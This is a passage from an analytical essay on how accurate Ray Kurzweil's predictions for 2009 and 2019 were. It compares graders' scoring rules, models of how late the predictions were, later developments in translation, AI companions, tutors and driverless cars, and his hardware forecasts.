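The 7 per cent and the 86 per cent are scores for different sets of predictions. Luu graded the dated entries in Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, not the 2009 chapter. He chose the list because Diamandis had linked to it to support his claim of 86 per cent accuracy, and he used the version that was online when Diamandis's article came out. The entries begin with a voice-activated typewriter by 1985, and about forty are for 2019 and only fifteen for 2009. Luu counted 4 correct out of the 59 he rated, or 7 out of 62 if three more that he thought arguable are included as correct.

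A low score on a list made up mostly of predictions for 2019 can't contradict a high score for 2009. The disagreement about 2009 is between Kurzweil's 86 per cent and the 42 and 30 per cent from the two groups of volunteers. Luu's verdicts still help to explain that disagreement, because he graded more strictly than the others and gave his reasons.

Luu graded each entry as written, counted near misses as wrong, and read "and" as requiring every item. One entry predicted that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. He marked it wrong because only the book-sized computers had come true. Kurzweil had marked the corresponding sentence in his book "essentially correct", citing e-book readers and small iPods. In the book, computers "range from rings and pins and credit cards" up to a thin book. Wikipedia's editors had turned this range into a plain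 list, so Luu was partly grading their paraphrase.

He declined to grade the prediction of a trillion calculations per second, because the figure means little unless someone specifies the kind of calculation. He accepted that people could give their computers spoken commands in 2009, but noted that this worked quite poorly.

### Intelligent roads

For 2009 Kurzweil predicted: "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel." He went on to say that local roads "are still predominantly conventional". Roads that steer cars had not arrived by 2009, or by 2011, and local roads were indeed conventional. The score depends on the rule:

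| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| One prediction, and every part must be true | 0% |
| One prediction, with half credit if half of it is true | 50% |
| Two predictions, graded separately | 50% |
| The second statement only explains the first, so it doesn't count | 0% |
| Two predictions, with nine times as much weight on the bold one | 10% |
| Two predictions, and a few experimental roads are enough for "in use" | 100% |

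The volunteers had to grade the two statements separately, and readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* argued about whether that made sense. One said that "A, though B" makes two independent claims, so each should get its own grade. Another replied that saying intelligent roads are mainly for long journeys already implies that local roads are ordinary, so the second sentence adds almost no information. The second reader has the better case, since the word "primarily" had already limited the claim.

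Armstrong used the rider differently when he graded the whole paragraph himself, reading it as making the highway prediction harder to meet. He reasoned that Kurzweil would hardly have called local roads "still" conventional unless intelligent highways were common, so a few experimental roads were not enough. Wikipedia's version leaves out the rider and adds driverless cars, so under Luu's rules it could only be a miss.

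Riders can change a score a great deal. Suppose a forecaster makes one bold claim, which fails, and adds three riders that almost anyone would have accepted. The passage scores 0 if it is graded as a single prediction and 75 per cent if it is graded as four. With nine riders it would score 90 per cent, even though the only informative claim was wrong.

Splitting can also lower the forecaster's score. Another reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that one false statement becomes four mistakes if three further statements assume it is true. If a chapter has ten other predictions, five of them correct, counting the failed group as one prediction gives a score of 5 out of 11, or 45 per cent, while counting it as four gives 5 out of 14, or 36 per cent.

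The different totals of 108, 147 and 172 probably explain only part of the gap over 2009. If the volunteers had found at least one true statement in each of the 127 predictions Kurzweil counted as correct, they would have reached about 127 out of 172, or 74 per cent. This estimate is rough, because the two divisions of the text don't match exactly. But the volunteers reached only 42 per cent, so they must have rejected many claims that Kurzweil accepted.

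### "Common" and "typical"

Some of that disagreement is over what words like "common" and "typical" mean. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* would call a thing "common" if it isn't surprising to see one, and "typical" if it is surprising not to. He thought Kurzweil used "typical" to mean only that seeing one isn't surprising, and "common" for anything on sale, whatever its price and however few people had it. By that usage, translating telephones would count as common once any were on sale.

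Nouns can be just as ambiguous. Kurzweil marked "At least half of all transactions are conducted on-line" correct by pointing to banks, stock exchanges and the currency markets, which turned over about $3.2 trillion a day in 2007. He added that automated programs increase the number of transactions further by breaking large trades into tiny pieces. A reader in 1999 could easily have thought the prediction was about shopping.

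Sometimes two graders agree on the facts and still reach opposite verdicts. Knapp, in Forbes, called the prediction of continuous economic expansion wrong in every way. Kurzweil marked it correct, relying on its opening words, "Despite occasional corrections". By his figures, American output, adjusted for inflation, rose by about 20 per cent between 1999 and 2009 and fell only in the last year. The grade depends on whether a financial crash counts as an occasional correction, which more data wouldn't settle.

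A loose enough reading can leave a prediction with no content. Kurzweil marked displays in eyeglasses correct because some existed. Luu rejected the Wikipedia entry on them because pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999. If a few specialised users are enough, the prediction was already true when the book came out. Luu wasn't entirely consistent, though. He gave a hesitant "yes" to glasses that turn speech into text for deaf people, partly because some people used them.

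### Late or half true

Tolerance on dates can't explain much of the 44-point gap between Kurzweil's score of 86 per cent and the volunteers' 42. Without the 12 predictions he called "essentially correct", his score falls by 8 percentage points, and the volunteers were also lenient, allowing two extra years.

Some entries in Wikipedia's list had no definite date, which caused a different problem. The list put translating telephones under "early 2000s". Luu took this to mean well before 2010, because the heading came before the one for 2010, and marked the entry wrong. He might have done so even with a later deadline, since he thought translations were still comically bad when he wrote in 2022.

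Two years is also a fifth of the time between 1999 and 2009, and one critic of Armstrong's first grading objected to the extension for this reason. The critic argued that if everyone expects a technology sooner or later, a ten-year prediction of it is impressive only if the timing is right.

Half-true statements have a larger effect on the grades. Kurzweil wrote that personal computers would come "in a wide range of sizes and shapes" and would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry. Rennie wrote in IEEE Spectrum that nobody would have disagreed if the sentence had ended after "shapes". Kurzweil counted the whole sentence as one correct prediction. A grader who split it could give one out of two, and a grader who required every part to be true could give zero.

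Partial credit is any rule that counts a prediction as at least partly right when only some of it happened, or when it happened late. Its effect is clear in the grades for ten paragraphs that Armstrong picked at random, five of which he found true to some extent. One reader, who graded them before looking at his verdicts, gave Kurzweil four out of ten and thought that was generous. Another gave him 10 to 20 per cent, and explained that Armstrong accepted a paragraph if most of it held up, whereas he had required every part to be basically right. He added that grading sentence by sentence would have given Kurzweil a higher score.

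Whoever adds up the results from the volunteers' five-point scale has to make the same choice. Luu argued that any prediction rated below "true" is false when read as written. Under that rule, the first group's score drops from 42 to 27.5 per cent.

### Safe predictions and mistaken graders

According to Luu, the correct predictions on his list tended to be "very boring". One was that there would be no global economic collapse. Another was that cochlear implants, which give some deaf people a sense of sound, would be widely used in 2019. The data he found showed their use rising slowly and steadily from 1999, so the prediction would come true unless something drastic interrupted that rise.

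Safe predictions are harder to identify than they seem. Kurzweil predicted that China would become a powerful economic player by 2009, and two readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* argued about whether this was obvious. One noted that China was already the world's seventh-largest economy in 1999 and the fastest-growing of the seven. The other replied that Japan had once looked just as unstoppable, and challenged the first to bet on China's growth over the next decade. The first reader expected the growth to continue but wouldn't bet on an exact rate. The challenge was sensible because hindsight can't help anyone judge a prediction whose outcome is still unknown.

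Graders can also get the facts wrong. A reader of Armstrong's ten paragraphs was about to reject the prediction of machines that help paraplegics walk, because he didn't know they existed, until he saw the news report Armstrong had linked to. Kurzweil complained that critics' information went out of date quickly. He wrote that in November 2009 some observers thought dictating freely to a phone was still far off, and that a month later a dictation program was the most popular free iPhone app. Luu left entries on nanotechnology and personal flying vehicles unrated because he didn't think looking them up would change the overall result.

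One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suspected errors on both sides, because volunteers might not know about recent products and Kurzweil might overestimate how widespread they were. The reader proposed showing graders Kurzweil's evidence and counting how many changed their verdicts, which would separate ignorance of the facts from disagreement about what the words meant. Only about a quarter of the volunteers' assessments came with comments, so most of their reasons are unknown.

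Luu also objected that the volunteers' score adds up votes. He thought the 2009 grading especially unreliable, because there were few graders and most of them had judged less than half of the list. Even if everyone had graded everything, the share of "true" votes could differ from the share of predictions that most graders judged true. If three graders each judged ten statements, and one called them all true while the other two called them all false, a third of the votes would be "true" even though a majority had rejected every statement. If two of the three called them all true, the vote share would be 67 per cent even though a majority had accepted all ten. Luu is right that the 42 per cent is a share of votes rather than of predictions, but this could make the figure either too high or too low.

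### Predictions that share a premise

At least eight of Kurzweil's 127 successes depend on companies distributing books, music and video as computer files. He gave himself separate credit for media existing as files, the wireless network that carries them, instant downloads to portable devices, most purchases involving no physical object, and online shops that let people sample and download. Three more entries cover buying a file permanently, renting it, and limiting access to a family or a particular computer. He marked seven of the eight correct and one "essentially correct".

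Downloads were a real success, but eight verdicts on them are much weaker evidence than eight unrelated successes. If the outcomes of *n* predictions have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information about the forecaster's success rate as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent predictions. A correlation of 0 means that one outcome says nothing about the others, and a correlation of 1 means that they all succeed or fail together. Nobody has measured *ρ* for the 2009 chapter, but even a modest 0.1 would reduce 147 predictions to the equivalent of about nine. For a success rate near 50 per cent, the standard error would rise from about 4 percentage points to about 16.

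### Scores that need probabilities

Kurzweil's lack of probabilities rules out the usual ways of scoring forecasts. One is calibration, which asks whether events that a forecaster calls 90 per cent likely happen about nine times in ten. Another is the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

over all the forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

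If a prediction comes without *p*, the grader has to invent it. Giving every statement a probability of 100 per cent makes the Brier score equal to the share that failed, so the score adds no information. With lower probabilities, the score changes with the grader's guess about Kurzweil's confidence. If 42 per cent of the statements came true, assuming that he was 90 per cent sure of each gives 0.47, and assuming 70 per cent gives 0.32.

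Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, ran into this problem with Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's forecasts for the year 2000. Its reviewer tested the forecasts against an implied likelihood of 90 to 95 per cent, and they did poorly. But many were so radical and specific that the reviewer found it hard to imagine Kahn and Wiener expecting such a high share to come true.

### Leniency or strictness

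Lenient grading makes sense for a reader in 1999 who wanted the general picture. Kurzweil's predictions usefully prepared such a reader for small wireless computers and downloaded films, even though computers did not end up in earrings. Luu accepted that scoring vague predictions and near misses has value. He also thought that a forecaster whose bold predictions all came true ten years late would have useful insights, despite losing every bet. But he thought Kurzweil's general picture was far off too, since it included self-driving cars, widespread augmented reality and something close to a cure for paraplegia by 2010.

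Strict grading is better for deciding whether to believe the theory behind the dates. Suppose someone who accepts the law of accelerating returns gives intelligent roads a 60 per cent chance by 2009, and a sceptic gives them 5 per cent. If the roads appear, the odds in favour of the theory rise twelvefold (60 ÷ 5). If they don't, the odds fall to about 42 per cent of what they were (40 ÷ 95). Both people would have been almost certain that local roads would stay conventional, so the odds hardly move when that prediction comes true.

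Luu used a similar example to answer people who wanted to give Kurzweil credit for boldness. Two forecasters each make 40 boring bets and win 7 of them, but one also makes 22 wild bets and loses them all. The wild bets don't excuse that forecaster's low score. Luu set out to check a claim of 86 per cent accuracy from an article about the Singularity arriving by 2029, and the strict grade is the relevant one for that use of the record.

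### Rules to fix in advance

A fair test would begin with predictions that leave little to interpret. Luu praised the economist Bryan Caplan for making bets with precise terms and stated odds. In that style, the prediction about roads might read: "By the end of 2009, at least a tenth of American interstate mileage will have equipment that steers private cars. Probability: 30 per cent." The numbers are invented to illustrate what the original prediction lacked. This wording also makes the qualification about local roads unnecessary.

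The forecaster and the graders would also agree beforehand on how to divide the text into predictions, how late a prediction can come true and still count, and whether a half-true one gets any credit. They would group predictions that share a premise, so that one success could not count eight times. Other informed people would assign probabilities to the same statements at the start, to show which were safe.

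Every grader would then judge every statement alone, and again after seeing the forecaster's evidence, and the organisers would publish both sets of verdicts. To catch mistakes, they could copy Arb Research, which graded the predictions of three science-fiction writers. According to Luu, the group reviewed the verdicts itself and offered a bounty for finding wrong ones.

The forecaster also has to keep to the original wording. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Brooks published dated predictions that ran to 2050 and promised to review them, in their original form, every New Year's Day for 32 years (Brooks, 2023).

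## How did the predictions for 2019 fare, and were the misses only late?

The predictions for 2019 did much worse than those for 2009. In spring 2020 Armstrong asked a new group of volunteers to grade them, and about two-thirds of the verdicts were "false" or "weakly false". Some of the predictions, especially those about software that talks, fit a common defence of Kurzweil, that he was right about what would happen and wrong only about when. But the delays vary so much from one prediction to the next that postponing all the dates by a fixed rule doesn't make them accurate.

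### More graders and lower marks

Armstrong divided the 2019 chapter into 105 statements. Forty-six people signed up with valid email addresses and 34 returned verdicts, compared with nine for the 2009 chapter. They made 3,078 assessments, or about 29 for each statement. As before, the volunteers worked through the statements in random order and used the five-point scale. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gave the results in round numbers, which add up to slightly more than 100:

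| Verdict | 2009 chapter, first group | 2019 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

The share of favourable verdicts fell from 42 per cent for the 2009 predictions to 24 per cent for the 2019 ones. One reader had predicted the 2019 results by shifting the 2009 figures towards "false". He expected 35 to 45 per cent of the verdicts to be plainly false, but the actual share was higher.

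Luu's objection that the 2009 grading was small and patchy doesn't apply to the 2019 grading, in which 24 of the 34 graders assessed every statement. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Armstrong changed the rules. He gave the 2009 predictions until the end of 2011 to come true, but the new ones had to be true in 2019. On the other hand, he told the earlier graders not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, and told the new ones to go by their intuitive sense of Kurzweil's words. Two extra years would not have been enough for the worst misses, such as convincing touch at a distance, to come true.

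To measure disagreement, Armstrong numbered the verdicts from 1 for "true" to 5 for "false" and worked out the standard deviation for each statement. It is 0 when everyone agrees, about 1.4 when the verdicts are spread evenly over the scale, and 2 when half the graders say "true" and half say "false". The average was 0.97, about what a statement would score if half the graders called it false and the other half couldn't decide. So the graders often differed by a step or two, but the low total doesn't come from averaging admirers with sceptics, because that would have put the average much closer to 2.

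The graders all agreed on only five statements, about telepresence, touch and simulated sex, and marked all five false. Kurzweil had written that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images sharp enough to make the caller seem to be in the room. He also predicted that a tactile environment would be "widely available and fully convincing", and that people would often prefer sex through it even with a human partner nearby. All of this depended on virtual-reality equipment that either didn't exist in 2019 or that hardly anyone had.

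The best-scoring prediction, with a mean of 1.3, was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. The second best, at 1.4, was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption but still have little privacy, because databases would record almost everything they did. Armstrong defended both. He pointed out that many people in 1999 foresaw utopian changes, so the survival of an underclass was not certain. A commenter on Slashdot replied, in effect, that every society has class conflict and always will. The commenter's argument is stronger, since the prediction only required a very old problem to last another twenty years. The privacy prediction deserves more credit, because Kurzweil correctly predicted two trends that could easily have seemed incompatible.

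Graders disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about the statement that computation would be everywhere, so a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue. Armstrong suspected that they interpreted "everywhere" and "rarely" differently, and perhaps had different students in mind. Another statement, that people now fully recognised that the brain has many specialised regions, received many "cannot decide" verdicts. One reader objected that this was a blindingly obvious fact rather than a prediction. Kurzweil probably included it to introduce the sentences that followed, about copying the brain's methods in software.

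### The year of the pandemic

The volunteers graded the predictions in spring 2020, when COVID-19 had closed schools and offices. Armstrong told them to ignore this and judge the world as it was in 2019. This mattered for at least two predictions, that most contact between teachers and students would be remote and that most meetings would be. Both were false in 2019 but looked true a few months later.

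One volunteer thought the predictions about online classes and meetings would not have been successes even with a later deadline, because Kurzweil had described the normal state of affairs and the move online in 2020 was a temporary response to an emergency. That seems right, because the pandemic caused the change. Video software was much the same in April 2020 as in December 2019, and another reader estimated that people had been able to hold most classes and meetings online for about ten years if they wanted to.

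The episode also makes it harder to say how late a prediction was. If a technology can do the job for ten years before people adopt it, the prediction could be said to come true either when the technology is ready or when people start using it. Someone who wants to show that Kurzweil was only slightly early will naturally choose the first date, although his predictions were usually about use.

### Ten years late, or half as fast?

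In *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations*, the economist Arnold Kling made a version of the claim in 2017 that the predictions were only late. He found that most of those for 2009 had come true only in the previous few years. He expected about half of those for 2019 to come true between 2025 and 2030, and the rest later still. Kling thought this was probably better than most people would have bet on in 1999. But he didn't list which predictions belonged in which half, as one commenter complained, so nobody can check the estimate item by item.

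In 2020 the readers of Armstrong's results discussed a similar claim, that the 2009 chapter was a mostly accurate description of 2019. One of them asked whether anybody had established this, and Armstrong pointed to a thread on a futurist forum. It's a thin basis for a theory. But if the claim is true, there are two simple ways to extend it. One is a constant delay, with everything arriving ten years after Kurzweil's date. The other is that change happens at half the speed he expected:

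actual year = 1999 + 2 × (Kurzweil's year − 1999)

| Chapter | Constant ten-year delay | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |

Both rules move the 2009 chapter to 2019, so its record can't show which is right. If the delay is constant, the 2019 chapter should describe 2029, and the machines in the 2029 chapter should arrive in 2039. At half speed, 2029 should look like Kurzweil's 2014, the 2019 chapter should describe 2039, and the 2029 chapter should describe 2059. The reader who set out these alternatives gave the constant delay about a 15 per cent chance of being right and half speed about 25 per cent, leaving about 60 per cent for neither.

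Neither rule can hold for every prediction. Both imply that the 2009 predictions should have taken until 2019, but the volunteers gave favourable verdicts to 42 per cent of them with a deadline of 2011. The rules make sense only as claims about the predictions that missed. The drop in the score from one chapter to the next fits half speed slightly better, because at half speed the error grows from ten years to twenty. This is weak evidence, because almost any forecaster would do worse over twenty years than over ten.

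Some predictions for 2009 had also still not come true in 2019, as both rules require. Kling called the forecast that people would create most text by dictation "a really big miss" and thought it remote even in 2017. A Slashdot commenter made the same point in 2020 about the prediction that people would routinely buy things from a virtual salesperson, often with an animated human face.

If Kurzweil's predictions are running a constant ten years late, the world in December 2026 has reached about the end of his 2016, and if progress is running at half the speed he predicted, it has reached about the end of his 2012. Under both assumptions, a prediction for 2019 that hasn't come true yet doesn't count against the defence that the misses were only late. More useful tests of that defence are predictions for 2019 that have already come true and predictions for 2009 that took much longer than ten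 extra years.

### Speech translation and live captions

Translating telephones were predicted to be in common use by 2009. In 2017 Kling thought they were only just emerging, and partly blamed uncomfortable ear buds and microphones for the delay. Translation is now an ordinary phone feature. In August 2025 Google introduced phones that translate calls in a synthetic version of the speaker's voice. The next month Apple added spoken translation of calls to the iPhone, and translation of face-to-face conversation through some of its earphones.

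This is very close to what Kurzweil described. It came eight years late if we date it from Kling's observation in 2017, or sixteen if we date it from when both main makers of phone software had built it into calls. Even the later date only marks when the feature was available, and a great many phones can have it without many people using it to talk to someone in another language.

Kurzweil predicted live captions in two forms. For 2009 he predicted that deaf people would have a portable machine that displays speech as text. Google released a free Android app that does this in February 2019, about ten years late. For 2019 he moved the text into glasses. *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong*, an essay that reviews eleven of the predictions for 2019, quotes him as writing that deaf people "read what other people are saying through their lens displays". Meta began selling $799 glasses with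 a small display in one lens that can caption a conversation in September 2025, about six years late. Kurzweil predicted that deaf people would use such glasses routinely, which has not happened yet, though the only obvious obstacles are price and comfort.

### Automated companions

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would be beginning to take automated personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (May 2019) flatly denied that this was happening. Its writer was thinking of video-game characters that let the player choose from a few lines of text.

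The denial was mistaken even then. Microsoft had launched Xiaoice, a chatbot designed for emotional conversation, in China in 2014, and the companion app Replika had been open to the public since 2017. Some people already described these programs as friends or partners. Because Kurzweil predicted only that such relationships would be beginning, a fair grader could say this part of the prediction came true on time.

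Much wider use came a few years later, with large language models. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022 and reached a valuation of over $1 billion. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American charity concerned with children and technology, 72 per cent of teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. That figure includes a good deal of casual experimenting, because the survey counted general chatbots when teenagers used them as companions. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, which is closer to what Kurzweil meant.

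Character.AI did not last as an independent business. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported in November in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The company's December statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, put the winning bid at over $32 million, subject to court approval. That is around 3 per cent of the company's old valuation.

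The bankruptcy is little evidence about whether people form these relationships. The company says the service will keep running, and the attorneys general were worried about the chats precisely because users had confided in the characters. The bankruptcy does count against the prediction if it meant that these relationships would be a settled and trusted part of life. The companions also differ from those in the book. They are mostly text and voice on a phone, while Kurzweil expected people to meet simulated partners in convincing virtual surroundings. "Caretakers" is a stretch, because a chatbot can remind someone to take a pill but can't help them out of bed.

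### Software teachers

For 2019 Kurzweil predicted that paper books would be rare and that most learning would take place "through intelligent, simulated software-based teachers". In 2017 Kling thought the teaching prediction had not come true, unless YouTube videos counted as virtual teachers. The May 2019 blog post used a more useful test. Its writer said nobody could download a history teacher and talk to it about history as they would to a human one.

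Anyone with a phone can do that now. General chatbots could hold a passable conversation about the causes of the First World War by 2023. That year Khan Academy, a non-profit known for free online lessons, introduced a tutor built on a language model. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, which asks questions and gives hints instead of going straight to the answer. Kurzweil's prediction was about four years early, judged by what the software can do.

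Kurzweil was much further off about where people learn. *Classroom 2040*, in the newsletter fitzyhistory, reports him saying that children know AI well and use it all the time, "but not in school". He said his ten-year-old grandson makes sophisticated films with it. He also acknowledged that students give their essay questions to a language model and submit the answers without learning anything. This use of AI is widespread in education, but it is not teaching, so a grader should not count it when deciding whether software teachers have arrived.

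Intelligent software teachers exist in 2026 and some students use them, but most formal learning still happens with human teachers in classrooms. "Most learning" is hard to define, and nobody has measured it. Two of Kling's commenters said they had learned far more from blogs than in a classroom or at university, and an adult who asks a chatbot about everything from tax to plumbing might say something similar today. But Kurzweil wrote about teachers and paper books together, so it's hard to believe he was picturing schools that still rely largely on both.

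### Automated driving

In the 2019 chapter, automated driving systems are "highly reliable" and "installed in nearly all roads". Human drivers still accounted for 99 per cent of traffic in May 2019, by the blog post's rough estimate.

Driverless cars now carry the public. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* explains their limits using the industry's scale of automation. A Level 4 vehicle does all the driving under defined conditions, such as certain cities, roads, speeds and weather, while a Level 5 vehicle can drive anywhere a person could. Waymo's robotaxis are the leading example of Level 4, and no system available to consumers has reached Level 5.

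Fortune's November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported that the service was giving more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This makes "highly reliable" a defensible description of the cars on city streets, but they do not drive on "nearly all roads". Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and the analysis covered less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of that distance.

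Freeways have been harder for driverless cars. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's from them, after several entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, and a week later its cars were still running only on city streets.

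Kurzweil expected automation to reach long-distance roads before local ones. He also expected much of the equipment to be in the road, while Waymo puts its sensors and computers in the car and uses roads as they are. Waymo's design lets a company start a service without waiting for a government to rebuild the highways, an advantage Kurzweil missed. But it also means that his original prediction may never come true, even late. If every car drives itself in 2039, a strict grader could still object that nobody installed the systems in the roads. A more lenient grader would accept the result and ignore the mechanism, which seems reasonable because most readers cared about the driving.

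### How well the delays fit

The table gives the delay for each case and compares the actual wait from 1999 with the wait that Kurzweil predicted. If the delay were a constant 10 years, every entry in the third column would be 10. If progress had run at half the predicted speed, every entry in the last column would be 2.

| Prediction | When it came true | Years late | Actual wait ÷ predicted wait |
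|---|---|---|---|
| Translating phones (2009) | 2017 to 2025 | 8 to 16 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Portable captions for deaf people (2009) | 2019 | 10 | 2 |
| Captions in glasses (2019) | on sale 2025, not yet routine | 6 or more | 1.3 or more |
| Relationships with companions (2019) | 2017 to 2022 | 2 early to 3 late | 0.9 to 1.15 |
| Software teachers for most learning (2019) | not yet | 7 or more | 1.35 or more |
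| Automated driving on most roads (2019) | not yet | 7 or more | 1.35 or more |

The two predictions for 2009 fit both rules fairly well. Companions fit neither, since they arrived close to the original date. The remaining three predictions could still fit either rule. If most learning and most driving are automated by the end of 2029, the constant-delay rule will look much better than it does now. That would require remarkable progress in three years, especially in driving, where the leading company can't currently use freeways without a human at the wheel. The half-speed rule allows until 2039, which is far more plausible for both, but a prediction that distant is also vague enough to be compatible with almost any view of AI.

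These few hand-picked cases can't settle whether the misses were only late, and they lean towards conversational software, where progress since 2022 has been unusually fast. A sample that included convincing touch or a life expectancy of over one hundred would contain more unfulfilled predictions. The cases do show that the delays don't cluster around one value. Someone who applied the ten-year correction in 2019 would have expected AI companions around 2029, but teenagers were already talking to Character.AI in 2023.

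One of Kling's commenters suggested another defense of the dates, which was to treat them as dates for laboratory prototypes. Products take much longer because they have to work in the awkward cases that a demonstration can avoid. His example was a Stanford self-driving car that had won a competition about ten years before Waymo began going to market. This probably describes some of Kurzweil's misses well. But it replaces his predictions about what people would routinely do with much easier ones about what would exist in a laboratory.

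### A score that can only rise

Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 statements again in 2029 and 2039 to test the two rules. He also noted a difficulty. Many of the statements are "once true, always true", so the score should rise over time as long as technology keeps advancing and there is no disaster. Once phones can translate speech, for example, they are unlikely to lose that ability.

A rising score is poor evidence for the law of accelerating returns. Suppose there is no such law, and each statement the volunteers didn't accept has a 5 per cent chance of coming true each year. Starting from 24 per cent in 2019, the expected score would be about 54 per cent in 2029 and 73 per cent in 2039. The 5 per cent rate is invented, but the score would also rise at other rates. A defender could therefore claim in 2029 that the 2019 chapter had turned out mostly right and that Kurzweil had merely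 been ten years early, even if progress had not accelerated and the predictions had not all been late by a similar amount.

Other predictions can be true at one time and false at another. The prediction of a continuing underclass was true in 2019 and could become false. Most classes and meetings were remote for part of 2020, but not afterwards. Waymo's passengers could take a driverless car on the freeway in October 2026 but not in late November. The result for such predictions depends on when they are graded, so a defender who can wait for a favourable year has an advantage that the original forecaster did not ask for.

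Recording the year each statement came true, by a standard fixed beforehand, would be more informative because it would show how the delays are distributed. If the predictions were all late by the same amount, the delays should cluster around ten years for both chapters. If progress ran at half the predicted speed, they should cluster around ten years for the 2009 chapter and twenty for the 2019 chapter. If statements come true at a slow, steady rate, there should be no cluster. The volunteers' verdicts don't show the delays, because they record only whether a statement was true by the deadline.

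## Did the hardware forecasts come true?

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts were numerical, so we can calculate how far short they fell and estimate how late they were. The personal computer he predicted for 2009 arrived on time, but the supercomputer he predicted for that year was about three and a half years late. His brain-equivalent machine for 2019 still doesn't exist at the price he gave, and his 2029 machine, equivalent to a thousand brains, looks likely to be decades late.

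The table compares his figures with the fastest supercomputer of 2009 and with three consumer graphics cards. These cards do many simple calculations at once, which also makes them good at running neural networks. The bit count shows how precisely a machine handles each number. Speeds are in calculations per second, and those for the cards are the makers' peak figures.

| Forecast | Measured | Arithmetic | Shortfall | Late by |
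|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 for $1,000 in 2009 | 2.7 × 10^12 (Radeon HD 5870, $379) | 32-bit | none | on time |
| 2 × 10^16 in a supercomputer in 2009 | 1.76 × 10^15 (Jaguar) | 64-bit | 11 times | 3.5 years |
| 2 × 10^16 for $4,000 in 2019 | 1.1 × 10^14 (RTX 2070 Super, $499 each) | 32-bit | 180 times | about 20 years |
| the same | 3.6 × 10^15 | 4-bit | 6 times | about 9 years |
| 2 × 10^19 for $1,000 in 2029 | 1.0 × 10^14 in 2025 (RTX 5090, $1,999) | 32-bit | 190,000 times so far | about 39 years |
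| the same | 1.7 × 10^15 in 2025 | 4-bit | 12,000 times so far | about 24 years |

Kurzweil gave the prices for 2019 and 2029 in 1999 dollars. After inflation, his $4,000 was worth about $6,140 in 2019, enough for 12.3 RTX 2070 Super cards. Each card does 9.06 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, so together they do about 112 trillion. His forecast required 20,000 trillion. His $1,000 was worth about $1,930 in 2025, close to the list price of one RTX 5090. Spending the whole budget on cards leaves nothing for the rest of the computer, so these comparisons make the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they were.

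The delays in the last four rows are projections. In 2025, $4,000 in 1999 dollars would buy nearly four RTX 5090s, which together are 49 times too slow in 32-bit arithmetic. Closing that gap takes 5.6 doublings, so at the measured rate of 2.46 years per doubling, discussed below, the machine would arrive around 2039. The 4-bit rows assume a doubling about every two years.

### The two forecasts for 2009

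Kurzweil checked the personal-computer forecast by pricing the parts. He allowed $400 for everything except the graphics card and up to $600 for the card. His examples included Nvidia's GTX 280, at 0.9 trillion calculations per second, and a dual-chip ATI card at 2 trillion. This is decent evidence, and "correct" is a fair grade, although most $1,000 computers sold in 2009 had far less powerful graphics hardware. He also cited the PlayStation 3 games console at 2 trillion, while noting that most of this was for graphics. The console's main processor accounted for about a tenth of the total.

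The supercomputer forecast caused more argument. One critic called it "wildly, laughably wrong", and Kurzweil replied that it was off by a few years. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. In November 2009 the leader was Jaguar, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 1.76 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). Sequoia, the IBM machine that Kurzweil was counting on, took first place in June 2012 with 16.3 petaflops, though he had quoted its theoretical peak of 20. China's Tianhe-2 was the first machine to pass 20 petaflops in the TOP500 test, with 33.9 in June 2013.

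Kurzweil's figure was 11 times too high, but the leading supercomputer reached it only three and a half years late because the top speed was more than doubling every year. If supercomputers had improved half as fast, the same error would have meant a delay of about seven years.

He had reached 20 petaflops by assuming that the best supercomputer would be 20,000 times faster than a $1,000 personal computer. That ratio was surprisingly accurate if both machines are measured in the same arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic, the GTX 280 did 78 billion calculations per second, and Jaguar was about 22,600 times faster. By this standard, which is the one used for supercomputers, a personal computer with that card also missed its forecast by more than a factor of ten. The Radeon in the table did better, at about half a trillion calculations per second.

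Kurzweil made a related forecast that idle computers on the Internet would form virtual supercomputers with the brain's capacity, and he marked it correct. His best example was Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' machines and was running at 3.9 petaflops, about a fifth of his figure for the brain. This grade was more generous than the one he gave the ordinary supercomputer forecast, which he marked only "essentially correct" because of the same kind of shortfall.

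### What counts as a calculation?

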